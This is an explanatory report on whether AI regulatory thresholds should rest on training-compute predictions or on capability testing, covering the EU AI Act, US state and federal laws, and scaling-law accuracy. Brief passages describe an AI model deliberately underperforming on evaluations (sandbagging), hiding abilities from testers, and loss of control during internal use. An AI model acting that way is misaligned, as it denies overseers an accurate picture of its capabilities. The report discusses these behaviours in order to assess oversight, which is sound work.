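# Theoretical prediction versus capability testing as a basis for AI regulatory thresholds

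## What is the difference between a threshold set by theory and one set by testing?

A regulatory threshold is a value at which legal duties begin, or beyond which a law forbids an activity. Examples are the blood-alcohol limit for drivers and the balance-sheet size at which banks face closer supervision. Several governments now want stricter rules for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. These rules need a threshold because most AI models pose no great danger and inspecting all of them would waste effort. Legislators care about capability, meaning what an AI model can do when someone competent prompts it, tunes it and equips it with tools, even if it doesn't normally do it. Regulators cannot measure capability directly, but they can predict it from a theory or infer it from how the AI model performs on set tasks.

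In a hypothetical case, two regulators assess the same AI model. It has 200 billion weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and its developer trained it on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The first regulator estimates the AI model's ability without running it. It starts with the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the total is 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so the run would occupy some 63,000 such chips for a week at full speed. The regulator then uses a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates an AI model's error or score to its size, data or training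 compute, to infer roughly how able the AI model should be. Deciding legal status this way is model-based certification, where "model" means the theory and not the AI.

The second regulator tests the AI model instead of doing a calculation, for example by asking it to find the flaw in a piece of software or correct a failed laboratory procedure. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out the model's best performance. Measurement-based certification means deciding the model's legal status from the test results.

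A regulator that relies on training compute can act earlier than one that relies on testing, which requires an AI model to test. A developer can estimate training compute from the planned design and dataset before the run begins, and Heim and Koessler add that a cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing anything secret. But training compute is only a proxy, used in place of a quantity that is harder to measure. According to Heim and Koessler, compute correlates with loss (the error in an AI model's predictions), loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, attributes most of the problem to the link between loss and capability, because loss falls smoothly as compute rises while practical abilities sometimes arrive in jumps. Testing measures capability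 directly, so it does not depend on that link.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Testing also has a limitation, which is that a regulator learns less when an AI model fails a test than when it passes. If a model breaks into a practice server, the result sets a lower bound on its capability, whatever its size. If it fails, the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it badly.

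*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) shows how much a result can depend on the way a model is tested. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws, a common class of software bug. A second project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding (supporting software that lets it use tools and work in steps), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. A law with a 50% threshold would have exempted GPT-4 Turbo based on the first result but covered it based on the second. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a capability claim that doesn't state how the capability was elicited describes a testing configuration rather than the model itself.

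A failure after months of expert testing is better evidence of inability than a failure after an afternoon. But *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a version of the asymmetry between passing and failing that holds however hard the testers try. The paper describes both the examiner and the AI model by the distinctions they can draw between inputs. A model that draws all of the examiner's distinctions and some extra ones can ignore the extra ones and answer like a weaker system, and the examiner cannot detect this from its answers. But a model cannot fake a distinction it is unable to draw, because it has to answer two questions identically if they look identical to it, and an examiner who can tell them apart will notice. A pass therefore shows the least a model can do, but not the most. The theorem covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a skill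 but not sufficient, so it is narrower than a theorem about hacking or virology would be.

Testing alone cannot establish an upper bound, a claim that an AI model can do at most so much. Testers try a finite number of prompts, tools and rounds of extra training, so to conclude that nothing else would work, they need a theory about the cases they didn't try. The bound then holds only if the theory's assumptions hold. Bounds on misuse by humans also rest on an assumption. Barnett and Thiergart accept that if evaluators are better than any attacker at drawing out an AI model's abilities, their failure is informative about what attackers could achieve. But that condition is an assumption about attackers, and it may stop being true if somebody steals the weights.

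### Three kinds of theory

Some theories are a much firmer basis for a law than others. The strongest kind is a proof from stated assumptions, such as Mahran's theorem. It assumes that a reply depends on the input only through what the AI model perceives, with nothing carried over from one question to the next. If this holds, along with some conditions on which replies count as acceptable, the conclusion follows. No experiment can refute the deduction, but the theorem guarantees nothing about a chatbot that keeps notes between questions, because that breaks the assumption.

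A causal theory with measured parameters is weaker. A parameter here is a number needed to get a prediction from the theory. (AI researchers also call a model's weights parameters, in a different sense.) For example, a car's braking distance is v²/2μg, where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the grip between tyre and road. At 30 metres per second, the car stops in about 66 metres on dry asphalt, where μ is 0.7, and about 460 metres on ice, where μ is 0.1. An engineer who understands the mechanism can apply the formula to speeds nobody has tried, but a wrong value for μ gives a wrong answer even though the physics is right. The engineer must also stay within the theory's range of validity, the conditions under which people have checked it against observation.

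AI has only rough sketches of theories that could set a threshold. The closest are what *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls risk models, which map the pathways by which a capability could lead to harm. The amount of harm depends on factors nobody can measure directly, such as the number and willingness of malicious actors. The researchers think estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable.

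A fitted trend is the weakest kind of theoretical basis for a threshold. A typical scaling law has the form L = E + a/Cᵇ, where L is loss and C is training compute, and researchers choose E, a and b to fit the curve as closely as possible to past training runs. Nothing in the formula explains why the next run should land on the curve. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, say that scaling laws are observations of past data and do not guarantee future results. Compute thresholds rely on such a trend and on the looser link between loss and capability. A fitted curve also gives a best guess, not a bound, since an AI model can turn out better or worse than the curve predicts. A regulator who wants something closer to an upper bound has to add a safety margin between the predicted value and the dangerous one. Heim and Koessler suggest a buffer of about a factor of ten in compute to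 allow for later improvements in how developers enhance an AI model after its main training.

A trend fitted to past data can stop holding. In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity, a form of loss, of 13 AI models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted about a seventh of the later fall. This trend was measured against release dates, not training compute, so the change does not refute any scaling law. But a fitted scaling law has the same weakness, because the fit does not show what produces the slope.

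### Where the two bases mix

A regulator who sets a threshold by theory and one who sets it by testing each need the other's method. The first needs tests to fit the scaling law and to decide where to set the threshold. According to Heim and Koessler, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP makes sense if the regulator has concluded that AI models like GPT-4 deserve oversight, and that conclusion comes from looking at what finished products such as ChatGPT can do.

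Regulators who rely on testing also need a theory to apply test results outside the laboratory. An AI model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but Barnett and Thiergart observe that attackers do not draw their problems from it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) faces the same problem when it compares company policies on cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold refers to what an AI model can do and Google DeepMind's to the extra harm one should expect, so the same capability can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Comparing them means converting test evidence into expected annual harm under stated conditions of release, which requires a causal theory with its own parameters.

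A trend sometimes supports the conclusion drawn from a test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer might argue from failed tests that an AI model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. The model might, however, have underperformed on purpose. According to the template, extra training on the task should expose this, because a model could resist such training only after a sudden jump in capability, and the smooth scaling trend of earlier models is some evidence against a jump. The template includes the caveat that extra training could still fail to bring out a hidden ability.

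### Triggers, limits and two kinds of error

A threshold can work as a trigger or as a limit. A trigger imposes duties, such as notifying an authority or running evaluations, but lets the developer continue, whereas a limit forbids the developer from crossing it. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes triggers as the established pattern in advanced economies. For instance, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk that the developer may rebut. Companies use tested capability in a similar way. Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines a capability threshold as a level that signals a need for stronger safeguards.

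Most limits on AI are only proposals. *The role of compute thresholds* mentions tiered schemes that would ban developing AI models above a certain amount of compute, with narrow exceptions. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

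Any threshold can miss a dangerous AI model or burden a harmless one. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) calls the burden a compliance tax, meaning the audits, reports and risk plans required of developers whose products pose no catastrophic threat. On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP could impose costs on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable AI models and defended Anthropic's proposal to lower it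 to 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Both men can be right. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run in 2024 cost about $70 million at 10²⁶ operations and $7 million at 10²⁵, so the lower threshold covers projects with a tenth of the budget. Moving a threshold or widening its safety margin reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better proxy.

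A mistake in a trigger usually does less harm than the same mistake in a limit. If a harmless AI model crosses a trigger, the developer loses money and time filing a notice, running evaluations and showing the results. Heim and Koessler would then let the developer drop any precautions that proved unnecessary. If the threshold were a limit, nobody would build the model, and the public would lose whatever good it would have done. The mistake might never be discovered, because the evidence that the model was harmless would have come from testing it.

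If a dangerous AI model falls below a threshold that serves as a limit, the developer can treat the activity as permitted. If the threshold is a trigger for evaluation, the model escapes attention, but an authority may have another way to bring it under review. The European Commission, for example, can classify an AI model as a systemic risk on criteria other than compute. Without such an alternative, missing a dangerous model with a trigger can be about as bad as missing it with a limit, because the model may never be evaluated.

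Heim and Koessler therefore use crude proxies to trigger light, provisional duties and reserve heavier, final ones for better measures. Koessler and colleagues go further and argue that training compute should not determine whether a risky activity goes ahead.

The argument for limits on predicted quantities is that testing can come too late. Barnett and Thiergart point out that training a powerful AI model and using it internally could itself end in loss of control before anyone evaluates the finished product. A limit meant to act earlier has to rely at least partly on prediction. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes loss as a shared measure for this purpose in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki asks developers to commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements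 until methods of monitoring AI reach a concrete milestone. Pachocki expects transformative new capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

Davidmanheim objects that loss figures are not comparable between firms, because Anthropic's AI models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast an AI model's strength after pretraining, the first stage of training, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which an AI model learns to write code and solve scientific problems, so two AI models with the same loss can differ widely in what they can do.

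## Which AI laws rely on computing power, and which on tested capability?

Most laws that single out powerful AI models use training compute to determine which models they cover, then require the developers to assess or test those models. Heim and Koessler recommend this order. The laws differ most in what happens once a model meets the compute threshold. In the EU, the developer can contest whether the model should be covered and the authorities can run their own tests, whereas in California the developer mostly has to publish documents.

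### The capability test in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models (ones that can do a wide range of tasks competently) began to apply a year later. The heaviest of these duties fall on developers of models "with systemic risk". A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

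So the legal test concerns relative capability. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the required level will shift as AI improves. A model that matched the best systems of 2024 could fall well short of that level if released now.

The Act calls for indicators and benchmarks to measure these capabilities, but leaves the Commission to specify them later. Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed a weighted index of benchmark scores for this purpose. Until the Commission specifies the measures, the Act presumes that an AI model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it holds automatically unless the affected party disproves it.

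An AI model can also belong to the class without crossing 10²⁵ FLOP, since the presumption is only one way to establish high-impact capabilities. But according to the European Commission, a developer must notify it only if the model meets the compute threshold, apart from a similar rule for companies that heavily modify someone else's AI model. The developer of a very capable AI model trained on 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have all the legal duties that come with the class without the Commission knowing that the model exists.

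The Commission uses compute more loosely to decide whether an AI model is general-purpose at all. It looks for more than 10²³ FLOP of training, roughly what developers use for a model with a billion parameters, together with the ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. Observed ability overrides the compute figure, so the rules exclude a model trained on 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech but cover an unusually versatile one trained on less than 10²³.

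### How developers count training compute

Developers may use any counting method that they judge accurate to within 30%. The European Commission describes two, and the simpler one is the rule of thumb from the previous section, written as a formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. The AI model uses about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and the training program uses about four to work out how to adjust the weight.

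Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold but well under half of the 10²⁶ FLOP that California, New York and South Korea use.

The formula fits dense AI models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. For other designs a developer can count from the hardware instead:

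C = N × L × H × U

In the formula, N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the average fraction of that peak the chips achieved. One of the Commission's examples is an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the total is about 10²³ FLOP. A newer H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, so 10,000 of them at 50% utilisation would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a little over three weeks.

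Utilisation is often the least certain of the four numbers, and an error in it changes the total by the same proportion. If a developer assumes the chips ran at 50% of peak and they ran at 40%, the true total is a fifth lower than the estimate. The 30% margin allows for such errors, but near the threshold it can leave unclear which side a model is on. The hypothetical AI model in the previous section had an estimated total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so with a 30% error the true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10²⁵. Its developer would still have to notify the Commission, because the duty depends on the estimate.

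The European Commission generally wants developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It can leave out the compute for safety tests, failed experiments and synthetic data that anyone can download. Low-precision operations count the same as high-precision ones, although they take less hardware.

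The most important exclusion is probably for distillation, in which a developer trains a small AI model to imitate a larger one. The compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total, so a distilled model can be much more capable than one would expect from its official figure. This weakens the link between compute and capability that the presumption relies on. The boundaries also leave firms some room to split or relabel their training runs.

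According to the European Commission, a company that modifies an existing AI model takes on a provider's duties if the compute it uses for the modification exceeds a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, the cut-off would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A developer must estimate total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly months before there is a finished model to test. If the estimate is lower, the developer must track its compute during and after training, and notify the Commission once it is clear the total will pass the threshold. In the notice, the developer gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how it arrived at it.

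The developer can contest the classification in the same notice but bears the burden of proof. The European Commission expects evidence about the AI model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, including "actual or forecasted benchmark results", and gives scaling analyses as an example of a forecasting method. A developer can therefore use its own theoretical prediction to contest the one based on compute. Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP using dated methods, and a scaling curve fitted to its smaller AI models predicts benchmark scores far below those of the leading systems. The company can submit the curve before training starts. The Commission will then assess whether the argument "manifestly" calls the presumption into question, taking into account how far the planned compute exceeds the threshold.

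A developer's forecast is rather weak evidence for this purpose. The developer has to show that its AI model will fall short of the frontier, which requires an upper bound on the model's capability, and a fitted curve gives only a best guess. Low scores from a finished AI model are better evidence, but they could also mean that the testing failed to bring out the model's full capability, and a developer that wants to escape the rules has little reason to test well.

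Several features of the procedure limit the harm from a mistaken exemption. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can reverse its decision. A developer also cannot win an exemption by pointing to its safeguards, because in the Commission's view an AI model that is safe only because of them still poses a systemic risk, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing.

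The Commission can also designate an AI model as posing systemic risk without a notification, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* include training compute, the size of the model and its dataset, benchmark results, autonomy, the tools the model can use and the number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, a figure that measures neither compute nor capability. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

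The EU can use designation to address very capable AI models that needed little compute. The Commission has to know about a model before it can designate it, so designation works better for popular products than for models that a company uses only internally.

The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without new legislation, and must do so when technological developments require it. As of April 2026, the Commission's question-and-answer page still gave 10²⁵ as the threshold and named no AI model that the Commission had designated. The Center for Data Innovation argued in 2026 that legal definitions of frontier AI should move with the frontier, since a fixed number covers a growing number of ordinary AI models as developers spend more on training. Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute and stay under the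 threshold.

The European Commission published its guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties took effect, but it could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate AI models itself, require safeguards, have a model recalled from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its own evaluations give the Commission test results that do not come from the developer.

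### Testing and forecasting under the Code of Practice

Once an AI model is in the systemic-risk class, its developer must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act sets no minimum score for these evaluations. A developer can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate.

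Developers that sign the Code's chapter on safety and security agree to define tiers for the systemic risks they identify, based mainly on what an AI model can do. For cyberattacks, a developer might put one tier at finding unknown flaws in ordinary software and a higher one at breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Evaluations indicate which tier a model has reached, and the developer has to describe in advance the safeguards each tier would require.

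Signatories must also forecast when they will have an AI model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on estimates pooled with other companies. Signatories must justify it and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

The forecast helps a company plan but does not change any AI model's legal status. A company that expects to reach a higher tier within a year has reason to start on the security that tier will require. A mistaken forecast does less harm here than in a rebuttal, because the company still has to test the AI model when it arrives. The main danger is a forecast that predicts too late a date, which would leave the company with a dangerous AI model and unfinished safeguards. The Code does not prescribe a forecasting method, so one company might extrapolate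 from benchmark scores and another might poll its researchers.

The Code also uses compute to schedule evaluations. Signatories run lighter evaluations at set points during development, and can define those points by how much training compute they have used. This helps because full tests may come too late, but a sudden gain in capability between two points would still go unnoticed for a while.

### The 10²⁶ threshold in the United States and South Korea

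President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the higher figure of 10²⁶ operations. Like the EU, the administration started with capability, with an order that concerned AI models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The order used compute as a stand-in until the Commerce Department could write a technical definition. Developers had to report to the government if they trained an AI model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Their reports had to cover planned training runs and the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to make an AI model misbehave.

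The separate compute threshold for biology was a thousand times lower, which makes sense if a small specialised AI model can be as dangerous in its own field as a large general one. The difference shows that a compute threshold depends on a judgement about what a given kind of training produces. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a revenue test. Before the bill passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) explained that developers that exceed only the compute threshold must publish a basic transparency report, while those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50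 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The revenue test spares small companies but does not measure how dangerous an AI model is.

SB 53 relies on tests chosen by the developer. A large developer must state in its framework which capability thresholds it uses and how it assesses them, but the committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Two companies could test the same ability in different ways, reach different conclusions and both comply. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus forming around having companies write and publish safety frameworks.

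SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate a model below the compute threshold. This matters more now that capable models need less compute. Based on figures Sam McCandlish disclosed, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 would not be frontier models under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act ended up close to SB 53 but started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered AI models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million, a category that a plain count of training compute tends to miss. It would have barred developers from releasing an AI model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a limit based on assessed risk. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments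 that removed the ban and adopted California's structure, including the $500 million revenue test. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The legislature left the compute threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ FLOP and adds criteria for how advanced and how risky the system is. A system must therefore cross the compute threshold to be covered, but that alone is not enough, whereas in the EU it is enough unless the developer rebuts the presumption. Developers of covered systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor for safety incidents and report to the science ministry. The law does not require a particular test for dangerous capabilities.

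### Testing in the proposed federal laws

Three bills in the US Congress, none of which has become law, would give tests much more legal force. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime, and would give the government power to block dangerous AI models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, goes furthest in relying on tested capability. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet the government's safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block their release. This is close to measurement-based certification, since legal permission would depend heavily on the evaluators' findings.

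The draft would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, or the inputs used to develop frontier AI models. Those inputs presumably include training compute, so the regulator could limit compute, which developers calculate, as well as capability growth, which evaluators measure. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem.

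Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026, would require approval before a company could release an advanced AI model. Independent verification organisations, not government staff, would do the testing. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies on such organisations, but its revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. A verifier could therefore find a serious danger even if the developer had failed no federal standard, and the government would have to use its own judgement to decide whether to block the model.

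The sponsors have said less about how an AI model would come under these rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as covering frontier AI but gives no compute figure or test score. Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act likewise refers to the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 placed more duties on larger developers. All frontier developers would publish transparency reports, large ones would also report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and very large ones would also be subject to the independent verification rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

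*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk with the same figures as SB 53: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. No evaluation measures this risk directly, so applying the definition to test results would again require a theory of how a capability causes harm.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that the Trump administration already runs a de facto licensing system. As of October 2026, the administration had not published the framework behind the system, and it was unclear which AI models the system covered. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn this system into law. They also report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

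| Law or proposal | What it computes | What it tests | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP; benchmark forecasts can support a rebuttal | Developer evaluates the AI model; Commission can run its own evaluations | Notification and risk duties; possible fines or recall |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Developer's red-team tests | Reports to the federal government |
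| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Capabilities, by methods the developer chooses | Published frameworks and transparency reports |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | Much as in California |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus criteria on technology and risk | No prescribed test; developer assesses risks | Risk management and reports to the ministry |
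| SAFE AI Act (draft) | No figure in the sponsors' announcement; could limit inputs to development | Government evaluators test before internal use or release | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | No figure in the reported description, which refers to "advanced" AI models | Independent organisations test | No release without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | No figure in the reported description; the original graded duties by size of developer | Independent organisations verify | Government can block dangerous AI models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

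## How accurately can scaling laws predict what an AI model will do?

Scaling laws predict an AI model's loss well, and its scores on ordinary benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) fairly well if the developer keeps its methods the same. There is very little evidence that scaling laws can predict dangerous abilities. A regulator who infers danger from training compute has to predict loss from compute, benchmark scores from loss, and what the model can do outside the test from those scores, and an error at any step carries over into the next.

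### From compute to loss

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% gives 2.30. Developers average this over a large body of text. According to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the most widely used formula for the average in 2022:

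L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for an infinitely large AI model trained on unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

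Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Other researchers later corrected these values, but they are good enough to show how the formula works. The hypothetical AI model from the first section had 200 billion weights and 10 trillion training tokens, which gives:

- Loss from limited size: 406.4/(2 × 10¹¹)^0.34 ≈ 0.058
- Loss from limited data: 410.7/(10¹³)^0.28 ≈ 0.094
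- Total: 1.69 + 0.058 + 0.094 ≈ 1.84

A loss of 1.84 means that the AI model typically gives the right next token a probability of about 16%. If the developer makes the model and the dataset each 3.2 times larger, training compute rises tenfold, from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds California's threshold as well as the EU's. The predicted loss falls only to 1.80, and the typical probability rises to about 17%. A regulator can't tell from these figures whether the larger model can write malware.

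The formula can still predict loss itself very accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast the company made shortly after it began training GPT-4. OpenAI fitted a similar curve to smaller AI models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It reported that the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. The report graphs the result but does not disclose GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders could not repeat the calculation.

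The accuracy of a scaling-law forecast depends on how well the developer trained the small AI models behind it. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the predictions on one with 268 million. They varied the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, they could not find a usable law. With 64 combinations they found a law, but its predictions were imprecise, and they got accurate predictions only with 256. Large models are less sensitive to these settings, so a developer who chooses them carelessly can still train a good large model after forecasting its performance badly. The researchers also warn that small errors compound as a forecaster extrapolates the loss further.

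A scaling law predicts the loss of an AI model trained competently, with the same kind of data and methods as the models used to fit the law. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs to models trained with DeepMind's 2022 methods, so a regulator who applied their numbers to another company's AI model in 2026 would get only a rough estimate of its loss.

### Why benchmark scores are harder to predict than loss

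Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, but a benchmark score may depend on only a handful of them. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the step in scoring at which results become hard to predict. They tested five families of AI models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced how each question was scored, from the probability the model assigned to the right answer to the final mark.

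An AI model assigns a probability to everything it could write next, including the right answer. The scoring program then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. It takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer and marks it right or wrong.

Compute is a good predictor of the probability, before rescaling, that a model assigns to the right answer. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After rescaling, only about 40% had a correlation that high, and the correlations for the final marks were lower still. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

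Schaeffer and colleagues explain the drop by the probability that the AI model gives to wrong answers. Suppose it gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly over the wrong options, at 0.2 each, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A smaller AI model that gives the right answer only 0.3 and each wrong option about 0.23 would answer correctly, so a larger model can do worse than a smaller one even when it gives the right answer a higher probability.

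These accidents do not cancel out over a whole benchmark. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the mark only if one of them is close enough to compete with the right answer, so gains and losses need not balance. To predict accuracy, a forecaster would need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. The researchers thought this might be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. However, among cases with the same probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

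This explanation applies to multiple-choice tests but does not carry over directly to tasks where an AI model writes a program or a proof. Scores on those tasks can be irregular for other reasons.

Scores on individual tasks often change irregularly as AI models improve. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse as loss improved, rose and fell, or followed no clear trend. Small differences between experiments also changed the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Some of this irregularity may reflect poor measurement, so better methods might make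 more tasks predictable. In one of the studies, a reading test showed no trend only because the models had such similar losses.

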